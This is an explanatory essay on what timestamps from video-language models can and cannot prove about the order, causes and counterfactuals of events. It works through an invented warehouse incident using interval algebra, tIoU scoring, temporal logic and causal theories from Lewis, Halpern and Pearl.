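# Claims about order and cause in video, and what timestamps can and cannot prove

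## What a timestamp shows and what it leaves to trust

A video-language model is an AI model that takes video frames and text, such as a question, and answers in text. Current models can summarise a recording, answer questions about it and attach times to the events they mention. Those times matter to anyone who must rely on an answer without having watched the video. If the answer places an event at 0:12 to 0:14, the reader can go straight to those two seconds of footage. *Watch, Remember, Reason* (2026), a survey of the field, calls more generally for answers that come with explicit evidence, such as timestamps, key frames or boxes around objects, so that people can check them.

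Many people want to know how the events in a video relate. *Caved or Convinced* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists incident review and procedure checking among the settings in which people consult these models, and gives the example of an operator who states that a car crossed before the light changed. An accident investigator wants to know what led to what. In procedure checking, a step may count as correct only if it follows another, as when a mechanic has to cut the power before reaching into a machine. A timestamp points to one event, and it is much less clear how far timestamps can support a statement about two events, or about an event that never took place.

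### A box falls in a warehouse

Take an invented recording from a warehouse. When a user asks what happened, a model reports three events, each with a segment, that is, a stretch of video given by a start time and an end time:

- 0:05–0:08: a worker releases a strap on a storage rack.
- 0:12–0:14: a forklift brushes the rack.
- 0:15–0:16: a box falls from the rack.

It then adds four claims:

1. The brush came before the fall.
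2. The brush caused the fall.
3. The released strap made the fall possible.
4. With the strap fastened, the box would have stayed on the rack.

The overseer is the person or model that must accept or reject these claims without watching the whole video. Suppose the overseer opens the three clips. In the first, a worker undoes a buckle and the strap goes slack. In the second, the side of a forklift touches an upright of the rack. In the third, a box falls off a shelf onto the floor. After watching these six seconds of video, the overseer has good reason to accept that all three events happened.

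The timestamps support Claim 1 fairly well. The second clip ends at 0:14 and the third begins at 0:15, so the brush came first, provided each clip contains its whole event. But if the box is already leaning when the third clip opens, it may have begun to lean at 0:11, before the forklift arrived, and the overseer has not watched 0:11.

For claim 2, the clips show a touch and, a second later, a fall, but not whether the touch moved the box. Somebody behind the rack may have pushed it, or it may have been sliding since the strap came off. The overseer could rule out some of these explanations by watching more footage, but would still have to infer the cause. For claim 3, the first clip shows a strap going slack, but not whether that strap was holding this box or would have held it against a forklift. Claim 4 is about what would have happened if nobody had released the strap, so no footage shows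 it.

An overseer could watch all sixteen seconds, which would help a good deal with claim 1 and somewhat with claim 2. But in a real recording, the strap might come off at the start of a shift and the box fall six hours later, and a clip showing both would be too long to reasonably watch.

### Four kinds of claim

Claim 1, an order claim, is that one event happened before, after or during another. Claim 2, a causal claim, is that one event caused another. Claim 3, an enabling claim, is that one event created a condition necessary for another. Claim 4, a counterfactual claim, is about what would have happened if an event in the video had been different.

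The distinction between causing and enabling follows *Visual Semantic Role Labeling for Video Understanding* (Sadhu, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduces VidSitu, a collection of about 29,000 ten-second movie clips. Annotators named one event for every two seconds of a clip, then marked how the events related. When event B follows event A, the annotator has four options. B is "caused by" A if it is a direct result of A, and "enabled by" A if A does not cause B but B would not occur without A. B is a "reaction to" A if it is a response to A, as when a worker jumps back from the falling box. Otherwise, the two events are marked as unrelated.

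Under these definitions, some of the four claims depend on others. Sadhu and colleagues relate B to A in these ways only where B comes later, so if claim 1 is false, claim 2 is false too. The enabling label includes a counterfactual, so claim 3 in this sense implies claim 4, and an overseer with grounds to reject claim 4 should also reject claim 3. Claim 4 does not imply claim 3, because claim 4 would also be true if the release had dropped the box without help from the forklift.

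The brush may pass the same test as the strap, since the box might also have stayed where it was if no forklift had been in the aisle. The annotator then calls the brush the cause and the strap the enabling condition based on their own sense of a "direct result", because the definition has no further test for that. An accident investigator could reasonably call the unfastened strap the cause instead. So part of the disagreement between a model and its overseer over claim 2 could be about words, and more footage would not settle that part.

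### Who has to take the model's word

Some overseers can't watch the video because they are models that read only text. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026) compares several systems that flag clips for a security operator. In one of them, perception models write a description of every four seconds of picture and list the objects, sounds and transcribed speech they detect, each with its time span. A reasoning model then decides from these notes alone whether the operator should look, and cites the notes it relied on. An overseer like this can't open the clip to check a note such as "A forklift brushes the rack, 0:12–0:14". It can only compare the note with other notes or ask another model what those two seconds contain.

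Other overseers could watch the footage but lack the time. Operators who review footage for violence "cannot watch everything", as Mokhtari and colleagues note, and researchers face the same constraint. The human annotators in *PlaylistEval* (2026) see 30-second chunks instead of the full segments their questions are about. A model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, chooses the chunks. It reviews both of a question's segments in full, with their transcripts, and returns the time ranges relevant to the question and to each sentence of the reference answer. This arrangement is sensible, but it means the overseer must also trust the model's selection. If somebody did push the box from behind the rack, an overseer who watches only the selected clips will find out only if they include that moment.

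A blind person listening to the soundtrack may well hear the crash at 0:15 and perhaps the forklift, but needs someone to describe the strap and the contact with the rack.

The law also keeps some overseers from seeing the footage. Section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code forbids the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, to publicly disclose any part of a video recording from a cockpit or, after a road or rail accident, from the vehicle. The Board must instead publish the transcript excerpts, written descriptions of the video and still images that it decides are relevant. An outsider who doubts the Board's account of an accident therefore has to work from text and stills that the Board chose. Of all these overseers, only the person short of time can check the three warehouse events in the way described above, and the others have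 to rely on a description even for those.

### How a time gets into the answer

How far to trust a time that a model cites depends partly on where the model got it. Cameras commonly record 25 or 30 frames per second, but a model usually receives far fewer. Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives a default of one frame per second, with a timestamp added every second, and warns that fast action may lose detail. At that rate, the fall of the box is reduced to one or two still pictures. Frames are sampled this way mainly to limit the number of tokens, the units in which a language model handles text or images, because a model can hold only so many at once. Each frame takes up 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 otherwise. Some newer Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model moves along the timeline, loads the parts it needs and adjusts the frame rate as it goes,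 so the frames it receives depend on what it was looking for.

*A Survey on Video Temporal Grounding with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes what usually happens next. An encoder turns the sampled frames into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers. An adapter converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The model then processes the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer.

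*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) separates three of the routes by which time can enter that sequence. The first is the pixels, as when the box is on the shelf in one frame and on the floor in the next. The second is text that states the time of each frame. The third is the position code, a number that marks a token's place in the sequence. A model could arrive at "the brush came before the fall" by any of these routes, and the overseer would read the same sentence each time.

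Designers have changed how video models receive clock time. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL tied its position codes to elapsed time. This produced very large and widely spaced numbers in long videos, and the model needed training videos sampled at many different frame rates to learn the scheme. Qwen3-VL instead puts a short text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. Designers can also print the time onto the picture itself. *TimeLens* (2025) compares such schemes and favours text before the frames.

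The model writes the time in its answer, "0:12–0:14", as it writes "forklift", one token after another. Its input includes the label for 0:12, but nothing in the procedure makes the model copy the label of the frame in which the forklift touches the rack. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, argues that this makes a timestamp risky reassurance, because its precision suggests that the model found the event there and so raises the reader's trust whether or not it did. His remedy, tried on a single animated film, is to extract the cited frame, have a model describe it afresh, and test the statement against that description. The check suits a statement such as "the forklift is touching the rack". But it tests one statement against one frame at a time, with neighbouring frames as a fallback, so it has no suitable frame to fetch for claim 2.

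### Scoring a segment

Temporal grounding is the task of identifying the segment of a video in which a described event happens. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the query is "person tidy up the floor" and the answer is 34.6 to 54.0 seconds. A second example also asks why the boy in green bent down on the sofa. The answer given is that he wanted to take a closer look at the baby, with 24.5 to 27.9 seconds as the relevant moment. An overseer who watches those 3.4 seconds can confirm that a boy bends down, but his reason is still an inference, of the same sort as claim 2.

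The standard score is temporal intersection over union, or tIoU. It compares the model's segment P with a reference segment R, normally one that a human annotator marked:

tIoU = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the time the two segments share divided by the total time they cover together. Identical segments score 1, and segments that never overlap score 0. Benchmarks report the mean over all queries (mIoU) and the share of queries for which the model's top answer reaches a threshold. *TimeLens2* (2026), for instance, uses thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

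Suppose the box falls at 0:15–0:16, and one model outputs 0:15–0:18 while another outputs 0:13–0:16. Each output overlaps the reference interval for one of the three seconds the two intervals cover together, so each scores one third, which passes a threshold of 0.3 and fails one of 0.5. But the outputs differ on claim 1, because the first puts the fall after the forklift brushes the rack at 0:12–0:14, while the second has the box falling while the forklift is still touching the rack.

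A segment with a low tIoU can even be better evidence. If a model cites 0:05–0:16 for the brush, it shares two seconds out of eleven with the reference and scores 0.18. *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025) defines two companion measures that help explain this score. The first divides the overlap by the length of the model's segment, which again gives 0.18. The second divides the overlap by the length of the reference, which gives 1 because the segment covers the whole reference. The overseer who opens this long segment sees the strap, the brush and the fall in sequence, which helps more in judging their order than three tight clips would.

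Some newer tests require more than a segment. *EG-VQA*, a benchmark by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), contains descriptive, temporal, causal and counterfactual questions, and the model has to support its answer with pieces of evidence, each consisting of a time interval and a description of the event in it. A piece counts only if it matches a reference piece in both time and meaning. This is close to what the warehouse overseer receives, and it guards against a correct time paired with the wrong event. But each event is still matched separately, so a model that cites the brush and the fall perfectly gets full marks for its evidence regardless of which one it says caused the other.

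## What two time intervals settle about order

If the three warehouse segments are right (0:05–0:08 for the strap, 0:12–0:14 for the brush and 0:15–0:16 for the fall), an overseer can confirm claim 1, that the brush came before the fall, without seeing the video or relying on the model's statement about order. The brush ends at 0:14 and the fall starts at 0:15.

*TimeLogic* (Swetha, Kuehne and Shah, 2025) builds a benchmark from four collections of videos in which annotators had already marked when actions happen. Its scripts turn these times into questions, such as whether a person did one thing before another, and compute the answers from the same times. *TLG* (Alavi, 2026), an entry in a competition built on the benchmark, looks up the original annotations and has a program compare the times. A video-language model alone got 53.4% of the competition's questions right. The score rose to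 67.4% when the program answered the questions the annotations covered and the model answered the rest, about 43%. This result shows that order can be computed by arithmetic once somebody supplies the intervals. It is not evidence that models can see order, because the program used the same annotations from which the benchmark's answers were computed.

### Thirteen relations

The general rules for this arithmetic come from *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (Allen, 1983). James Allen, a computer scientist, wanted programs to reason about events that can't be dated exactly, as in "We found the letter while John was away." He treated each event as an interval and listed the thirteen ways two intervals can be related: the seven in this table and the inverses of all but "equals".

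| Relation | What it means | X, if Y is the brush (12–14 s) | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | X ends before Y starts | 5–8 | after |
| meets | X ends at the moment Y starts | 10–12 | met by |
| overlaps | X starts first and ends partway through Y | 11–13 | overlapped by |
| starts | X and Y start together, X ends first | 12–13 | started by |
| during | X starts after Y and ends before Y ends | 12.5–13.5 | contains |
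| finishes | X starts after Y, and they end together | 13–14 | finished by |
| equals | X and Y start and end together | 12–14 | |

Any two intervals with definite start and end points have exactly one of Allen's thirteen relations. Claims about order in ordinary English often fit several, so Allen represents a claim as the set of relations it allows. There are 2¹³, or 8,192, such sets. "The two forklifts were never in the aisle together" becomes the set {before, after, meets, met by}. A system that stores only a range of possible dates for each event can't represent that claim.

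Two known relations often fix a third. If the brush happened during the forklift's trip down the aisle, and the trip ended before an alarm sounded, then the brush came before the alarm. According to *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), 97 of the 169 combinations leave only one possible relation. Other combinations leave several, and a few leave all thirteen. For example, if the overseer knows only that the strap came off before the fall and that the fall came after the brush, any of the thirteen relations could hold between the strap coming off and the brush.

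### Finding a contradiction without the video

These rules let an overseer test a set of order claims against one another. Suppose a model's long incident summary contains three statements, pages apart:

- The forklift brushed the rack while a supervisor was in the aisle.
- The supervisor left before the alarm sounded.
- The alarm was already sounding when the forklift touched the rack.

The first two claims imply that the brush ended before the alarm began, and the third denies this. So at least one of the three is false, and the overseer knows this without opening any clips.

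For every pair of events, Allen's algorithm stores the relations that are still possible. When a new claim is added, the algorithm uses each third event to derive what the claim implies about other pairs, then removes the relations that no longer fit. If a pair has no relation left, the claims contradict one another. In Allen's example, somebody touches a light switch while John is out of the room, and John is there later, when the light goes out. After the first half, John's stay could have come before or after the touch. The second half rules out the first possibility, so John must have come in after the touch or just as it ended.

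The algorithm can miss contradictions. Allen notes that it guarantees only that any three events fit together, and he gives a network of four events that passes even though no timeline satisfies it. When claims leave several relations possible between two events, a full check can take time that grows exponentially with the number of events. Checking is much easier when each claim allows only one relation. Each claim then reduces to statements that one start or end is earlier than another or simultaneous with it, and the claims are contradictory exactly when a chain of these statements leads from a moment back to itself and includes at least one "earlier".

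An overseer can also check a model's sentences against its timestamps. If the model gives 0:12–0:14 and 0:15–0:16 for the two events, writing that the box fell "as the forklift touched the rack" contradicts those times, because the intervals don't overlap. However, a model could invent a timeline and base all its order claims on it, and those claims would be perfectly consistent. Passing these tests shows that the claims could all be true together, but whether they are true depends on the accuracy of the timestamps.

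### When each boundary may be off

If each reported start or end can be wrong by up to *e* seconds in either direction, the brush may have ended as late as 14 + *e*, and the fall may have begun as early as 15 − *e*. The true gap between them is therefore at least 1 − 2*e* seconds. In general, "before" is certain only when the reported gap exceeds 2*e*.

For the brush and the fall, *e* therefore has to be under half a second. If it is between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, the brush still started first, but the box may have begun to fall while the forklift was touching the rack. Above 1.5 seconds, the fall may have started first, and above 2, it may have ended before the forklift reached the rack. A model that receives one frame per second can miss a boundary by nearly a second even if it reads every frame correctly. The strap and the brush are four seconds apart, so any *e* under two seconds is enough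 to order them. If the strap came off six hours before the fall, hardly any realistic error would change their order.

The margin of 2*e* covers the worst case, in which the two errors close the gap from both sides. If a model places every event one second late, the order survives. Eggert (2026), in *PAA*, replaces the worst case with a probability. If both errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that the first moment really preceded the second is

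P = Φ(Δ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Δ is the reported gap, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the given value. For the end of the brush and the start of the fall, Δ is 1. With standard deviations of half a second, the chance that the brush ended first is 92%, and with standard deviations of one second it is 76%. For the strap and the brush, it is 99.8% even with the larger errors.

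I would trust such figures only for a model whose wrong timestamps still fall close to the right moment. A model that sometimes cites a completely different part of the video has no useful *e*, and a normal distribution fitted to its ordinary errors would make those larger errors look almost impossible.

### What tIoU hides

A tIoU score does not give *e*, and predictions can pass a tIoU threshold while getting the order of events wrong. Suppose the true segments are 12–14 seconds for the brush and 15–16 for the fall. If a model puts the brush at 13.3–14, it scores 0.7/2 = 0.35, and if it puts the fall at 12.7–16, it scores 1/3.3 = 0.303. Both pass a threshold of 0.3, yet the predicted fall starts 0.6 seconds before the predicted brush. At a threshold of 0.5, the model can still put the brush at 12–16, which scores 2/4 = 0.5. If it also places the fall correctly at 15–16, the box falls while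 the forklift is still touching the rack in the predicted timeline.

How high would the threshold have to be? A prediction that runs *d* seconds past one end of an event of length *L* scores at most *L*/(*L* + *d*). It follows that two predictions are sure to stay apart only if both score above

(*L*₁ + *L*₂) / (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *g*)

where *g* is the true gap. For the brush and the fall this is 3/4, which is stricter than the usual top threshold of 0.7. Predictions of 12–14.8 and 14.6–16 both score 0.71 and still overlap. For two ten-minute jobs with one second between them, the required score is above 0.999. For the brush and a fall one hour later, it is below 0.001. The same tIoU can thus be far too low for one order claim and far more than enough for another.

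If the true brush ends before the true fall starts, and each predicted segment overlaps its own true segment, the predicted order cannot be completely reversed, with the fall over before the brush begins. Because of the overlap, some moment *p* lies in both the predicted and the true brush, and some moment *q* lies in both the predicted and the true fall. Since *p* is in the true brush and *q* is in the true fall, *p* is earlier than *q*. But if the predicted fall ended before the predicted brush began, *q* would be earlier than *p*, which is a contradiction.

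An overseer can reason in the same way about the clips. If an earlier clip shows some of the brush and a later clip shows some of the fall, the overseer can conclude, without estimating *e*, that the fall did not end before the brush began. To establish that the brush came "before" the fall, the overseer has to see the brush end and the fall begin, which usually means extending each clip slightly. For two particular events in one continuous recording, a few seconds around those two boundaries can settle the order without anyone watching the footage in between, whether the events are one second or six hours apart.

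### When does a fall begin?

All of this assumes that each event has a definite start and end. Suppose the box begins to tip at 13.5 seconds and leaves the shelf at 15. If the fall includes the tipping, the brush overlaps the fall, and if it doesn't, the brush comes before it. Two careful annotators could disagree about this without either misreading a frame. Allen thought that one can always "turn up the magnification" on an event and find smaller events inside it, which was one of his reasons for using intervals instead of instants.

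Eggert handles part of this with a tolerance. X comes before Y only if the gap is longer than the tolerance, and a shorter gap counts as "meets". When one event ends just as the next begins, a shift of a tenth of a second then doesn't change the answer. But someone has to choose the tolerance, and 1.5 seconds would change claim 1 from "before" to "meets".

A related problem arises when the verb in a claim describes a different event from the one timestamped. *Temporal Evidence Routing with Structured Visual Evidence for TimeLogicQA* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), another competition entry, defines "take" as a visible change into possession, so footage of a person holding an object does not count as footage of taking it. If a worker is holding the loose strap at 0:13, he may have picked it up before the brush or during it. Even a perfect timestamp for "holding" does not establish whether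 he took the strap before or after something else that happened shortly earlier.

### The wrong occurrence

Suppose the forklift comes back and brushes the rack again at 0:18–0:20. If a model cites this second brush, the event is real and the times are accurate, so an overseer who opens the clip will see what the model described. But comparing the timestamps now puts the brush after the fall. The proof above doesn't apply, because the predicted interval no longer overlaps the brush that the claim was about.

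When events repeat, "before" needs a rule, and the competition entries used different ones. For chains of events, Alavi's program compares first occurrences. It requires every occurrence of the first event to end before any occurrence of the second begins only for "always before". Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLogic Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, instructed their model that plain "A before B" means the last A precedes the first B. With brushes at 0:12 and 0:18 and a fall at 0:15, comparing first occurrences gives yes and the rule of Xu and colleagues gives no. The benchmark's formula for "always before" is even stricter. Read literally, it requires the first event to be happening at every moment before the second, so a two-second brush starting at 0:12 could not satisfy it.

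Claims about every occurrence also need different evidence. The overseer can reject "the brushes all came before the fall" with one clip of a brush after the fall, but to accept it, they have to know that the model's list of brushes is complete. Clips of the listed brushes can't establish that. Sun and colleagues note that a single missed occurrence can reverse the answer to an "always" question.

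### The video's clock and the world's

A timestamp gives a position in a video file. In one continuous recording from one camera, events appear in the order they happened in the warehouse. A time-lapse changes the gaps between events but keeps their order. Editing can change the order too. A safety film might open with the falling box and then go back to the forklift, so correct timestamps would put the fall first. In a compilation, the forklift and the box may come from different days. If the film repeats the fall in slow motion, that single event has two correct segments.

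Before applying the arithmetic to edited footage, the overseer has to know the order in which the shots were recorded, which a caption or a clock on the wall may show. A hard cut between 0:14 and 0:15 should at least make the overseer suspicious, since any amount of time may be missing there, but the three separate clips from the warehouse would not show that cut.

The order of events can also be uncertain in unedited footage if it comes from several cameras. Suppose one camera records the brush and another records the fall, and their clocks may differ by up to *d* seconds. The true gap is then at least 1 − 2*e* − *d*. If *d* is more than 1, the order remains open even with perfect boundaries, so better timestamps from the model would not help. An event that both cameras captured, such as the crash of the box, can be used to work out the difference between the clocks.

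### Checking answers with temporal logic

Researchers have built systems that apply such rules to real video. Most use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (2024) uses a vision-language model to assess individual frames and a separate program to track how events follow one another. On driving footage, its F1 score for identifying complex events was 9 to 15% higher than that of systems that used GPT-4 for the reasoning. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms.

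*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to questions about long videos. A language model first turns the question into a formula over simple statements, such as "woman places topping". A vision-language model then goes through the video, sampled at three frames per second, and estimates how likely each statement is to be true in each short window. The system uses these estimates to build a chain of states that follows the video, and a program called a model checker computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula. Once that probability passes a threshold, the system cuts out the matching stretch, widens it if the question calls for more context, and gives it to a video-language model, which answers the question. On questions about what happened before or after an event, this raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 50.4% to 60.1%. When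 the researchers removed the logic and instead asked a model which stretches were relevant, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 40.1%.

The logic evidently helps to find the right footage, but it checks only which footage goes to the answering model. Nothing checks the model's answer. Shah and colleagues describe the verifier as exact once the system has correctly established which statements hold in which frames. If the detector misses a brief or partly hidden event, the formula can evaluate to false even though the sequence took place. If it detects an event that isn't there, the formula could evaluate to true even though the sequence did not take place. The states also follow the order of the frames, so a flashback would count as a later event.

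The translation into logic can also go wrong. In the paper's running example, a woman pours hot water over granola, spoons in yogurt and then adds a topping. Under the usual rules of temporal logic, the printed formula requires the pouring and the spooning to happen at the same moment, but the accompanying picture places them twenty frames apart. So a formal check can be carried out correctly and still test a slightly different claim from the one in the sentence.

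The TimeLogic competition shows most clearly how good the event detection has to be. For the questions without annotations, Alavi tried three ways of having models reconstruct the timeline, but none beat asking a model directly. The best scored 67.1%, against 67.4% for asking directly, and the worst scored 56.6%. Alavi concludes that the times must come from annotations, but the results of Sun and colleagues count against so general a conclusion. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro list the occurrences of each event, applied fixed rules to the list and scored 81.8%, compared with 62.5% when they asked Gemini directly. Xu and colleagues used the same model with timestamped frames and repeated searches of the video, and scored 77.1%. Alavi's timelines came from weaker models, which probably explains much of the difference.

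The 19-point gain that Sun and colleagues attribute to explicit temporal reasoning can't be credited to the rules alone, because their system also chose different frames for different videos and defined the verbs more strictly. Their program marks a case as unresolved when the evidence is missing or inconsistent, then falls back on the original model's answer. That makes sense in a competition, where a blank answer scores nothing, but an overseer would want to know which answers the rules had left unresolved.

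## Why intervals do not settle cause or what would have happened

Suppose accurate timestamps have established that the forklift stopped touching the rack before the box began to fall. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave two accounts of what would make such a sequence a case of cause and effect. He first called a cause an object followed by another, where all things similar to the first are followed by things similar to the second. He then added, as if rephrasing this, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, points out that these are different claims. An overseer with enough timestamped footage could collect evidence for the first, but the second is about what would have happened if the forklift had not touched the rack, which no camera recorded.

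### Regular succession

On Hume's first account, the regularity view, the brush caused the fall if falls always follow brushes of that kind in those circumstances. In the modern version Lewis gives, a cause is any member of a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the effect, given the laws of nature. No condition in the set can be superfluous. In the warehouse, the set might contain the loose strap, the brush and the box's position on the shelf.

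One of Lewis's objections is that mere side effects can pass this test. A lamp on the rack might flash only when the rack is knocked hard enough to bring down an unstrapped box. Suppose the flash is correctly timestamped at 0:14 and the box falls at 0:15. A fall has followed every such flash in the past, but the lamp did not bring down the box. As Lewis notes, requiring causes to come before their effects doesn't help, because the side effect does come first.

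### The but-for test and its backup problem

Lewis starts instead from Hume's second sentence. If two events both happened, the second depends causally on the first when the second would not have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. To explain "would", Lewis compares the actual world with other possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The box would have stayed up without the brush if some world with no brush and no fall is more like the actual world than any world with no brush and a fall.

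The most similar worlds normally match ours until just before the event and then differ as little as possible. To test the brush, we imagine the same warehouse up to 0:12 and then a forklift that passes a few centimetres further from the rack. To test the flash, we imagine a dead bulb, which is a smaller change than sending the forklift down a different path. With the bulb dead, the forklift still brushes the rack and the box still falls, so the flash was not a cause. Lewis admits that similarity between worlds is vague and causation is therefore somewhat vague too.

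The but-for test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. Suppose a worker behind the rack is about to push the same box off the shelf. He sees the forklift touch the rack and steps back, and the shaking tips the box over. If the forklift had not touched the rack, he would have pushed the box and it would have fallen anyway. The forklift's contact therefore fails the test, although it plainly caused the fall. Philosophers call this preemption.

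Lewis answers that a cause need only be linked to its effect by a causal chain, in which each event depends on the one before. Here, the shaking depends on the forklift touching the rack, and the fall depends on the shaking. Without the shaking, the forklift would still have touched the rack and the worker would still have stepped back, but the box would have stayed where it was.

But suppose the worker notices nothing, and his hands are just short of the box when it tips. If the shaking, or any other link between the brush and the fall, had been missing, he would have pushed the box a moment later, so Lewis has no chain of dependence to use. In the standard example, which Halpern (2015) takes as his test case in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have.

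Doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls the revision fairly radical. In *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004), he took it as obvious that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. But *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), a doctoral dissertation, defends that analysis and calls the debate over how to replace it premature.

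One could defend it using the timestamps. The fall at 0:15 is arguably a different event from the fall the worker would have produced at 0:16, and the earlier fall did depend on the brush. But then anything that changes the time of a fall becomes one of its causes. Somebody who grabbed the box and held it up for one second before losing his grip would have caused it to fall.

### Holding fixed what did happen

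Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by applying it to a structural model, which is a list of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. Background values come from outside the equations. To find out what would have happened without the brush, we replace the equation for the brush with "no brush", keep the other equations, and work out the result.

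In outline, an event is then an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- Both the event and the outcome happened.
- Changing the event would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held fixed.
- The event contains nothing superfluous. A brush combined with a driver's sneeze doesn't count.

Whether an event counts as a cause depends on which variables one may hold fixed, and at what values. Halpern and Pearl allowed values that differ from the actual ones, subject to a further restriction. Their definition counted some events as causes that it should not have, and Halpern's later version permits only actual values.

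His version handles the worker who notices nothing. Let the variables be whether the forklift brushes the rack (B), whether the worker reaches for the box (W), whether the shaking tips the box (K), whether the worker pushes it off (P) and whether it falls (F). The equations are:

- K = B
- P = W and not K
- F = K or P

The forklift brushed the rack, the worker was reaching, and the shaking tipped the box. The worker never pushed it. If we remove the brush, then under the equations the worker pushes the box and it falls. But if we also hold fixed that he did not push it, the box stays on the shelf, so the brush was a cause. The worker's reaching was not a cause, because without it the shaking still tips the box, whatever else we hold at its actual value.

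We held fixed that the worker never pushed the box, and footage could confirm this if a camera covered the back of the rack. Times can also matter. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, two fires advance on a house, and the one that burns it down first is the actual cause. Once we know that either fire would destroy the house, we can tell from accurate arrival times which one did.

Adding times to a structural model doesn't supply its equations, which must come from another source. Halpern notes that giving each variable a time index changes nothing essential in the analysis of the two rocks. Halpern and Pearl hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a structural model. They count this as an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better represents the world.

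### One video, two sets of equations

The same video can fit two structural models that disagree about claim 2, that the brush caused the fall.

On a dry shelf, friction holds the box in place. The box falls (F) if and only if the worker has released the strap (S) and the forklift brushes the rack (B), so F = S and B.

On an oily shelf, the box had already slid forward until the strap stopped it. When the strap goes slack at 0:08, the box starts sliding again at one centimetre per second. After seven centimetres, at 0:15, it tips over the edge. The brush makes no difference, so F = S.

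If the camera faces the rack from the front, seven centimetres of movement towards the lens doesn't show. The three events also happen at the same times in both cases, so the frames are the same. Any video-language model that gives the same output for the same input will therefore list the same events and times for both.

| Strap released? | Rack brushed? | Dry shelf | Oily shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
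| yes | yes | falls | falls |
| yes | no | stays | falls |
| no | yes | stays | stays |
| no | no | stays | stays |

The recording shows only the top row. Claim 2 depends on the row below, where the forklift misses the rack and the two structural models predict different outcomes. More accurate timestamps for the three events would not help, and neither would watching all sixteen seconds from this angle. A side view might help, because it could show the box creeping.

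Claim 4, that the box would have stayed up with the strap fastened, is true in both cases. An overseer who has narrowed the possibilities to these two can therefore accept claim 4 while still doubting claim 2. But other structural models also fit the video. If the strap was holding a different box, then F = B, and claim 4 is false.

Alternatively, either event alone may have been enough to bring the box down, so that F = S or B. People who agree on the equations can then still disagree about the cause if they use different definitions. The brush is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, but under Halpern's later version it is only part of a cause, which consists of the release and the brush together.

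### Pearl's three levels

What if the overseer had thousands of recordings from the same warehouse? Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this use of structural models, sorts causal questions into three levels:

- **Association:** In recordings where a forklift brushes a rack, how often does a box fall?
- **Intervention:** If somebody made forklifts brush racks, how often would boxes fall?
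- **Counterfactual:** Given that this forklift brushed the rack and this box fell, would the box have fallen without the brush?

Answers at one level can mislead about the next. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, and these are the people the drug helps. Forklifts could likewise brush racks mostly in crowded aisles where the boxes were already badly stacked. More footage of those aisles would give a better estimate of the association, but it would not show the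 effect of the brushing. Granger-style tests, which check whether one series of measurements helps to predict another, have the same limit.

Experiments can show the effect of an intervention without showing what would have happened otherwise in a particular case. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two possible worlds in which the recovery rate is 50% with or without a treatment. In one, the treatment does nothing. In the other, it saves half the patients, who would have died without it, and kills the other half, who would have recovered. Observation and controlled trials give the same figures in both worlds. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first world, but would have lived without it in the second.

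### What the hierarchy theorem says

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of gap almost always exists. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers structural models that have a probability distribution over the background values, a finite number of observable variables with finitely many values each, and no causal loops. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one for a given model if every model with the same observable variables that fully agrees with it at the lower level also fully agrees with it at the higher level. The theorem states that the models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, where models that agree at all three levels count as one. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of being an exception.

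Associations alone never determine what an intervention would do, but the results of interventions do determine counterfactuals in some cases. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the example of a fully deterministic structural model whose background conditions never vary. If the same set-up always produces the same result, an experimenter can learn what would have happened without the brush by repeating the set-up without it. The warehouse equations are deterministic too, but some boxes stand on oil and others don't, so the experimenter would have to recreate the shelf as it was under this particular box.

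The theorem concerns distributions. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) defines even the lowest level of the hierarchy by the joint distribution of the observable variables, which an endless supply of recordings would reveal. One video is a single draw from that distribution, so the theorem does not prove that claim 2 is uncheckable. The point of the table above holds without the theorem. Endless footage might even distinguish the dry shelf from the oily one, since it would include loose straps on racks that no forklift touched, but the overseer would have to assume that those racks were otherwise like this one.

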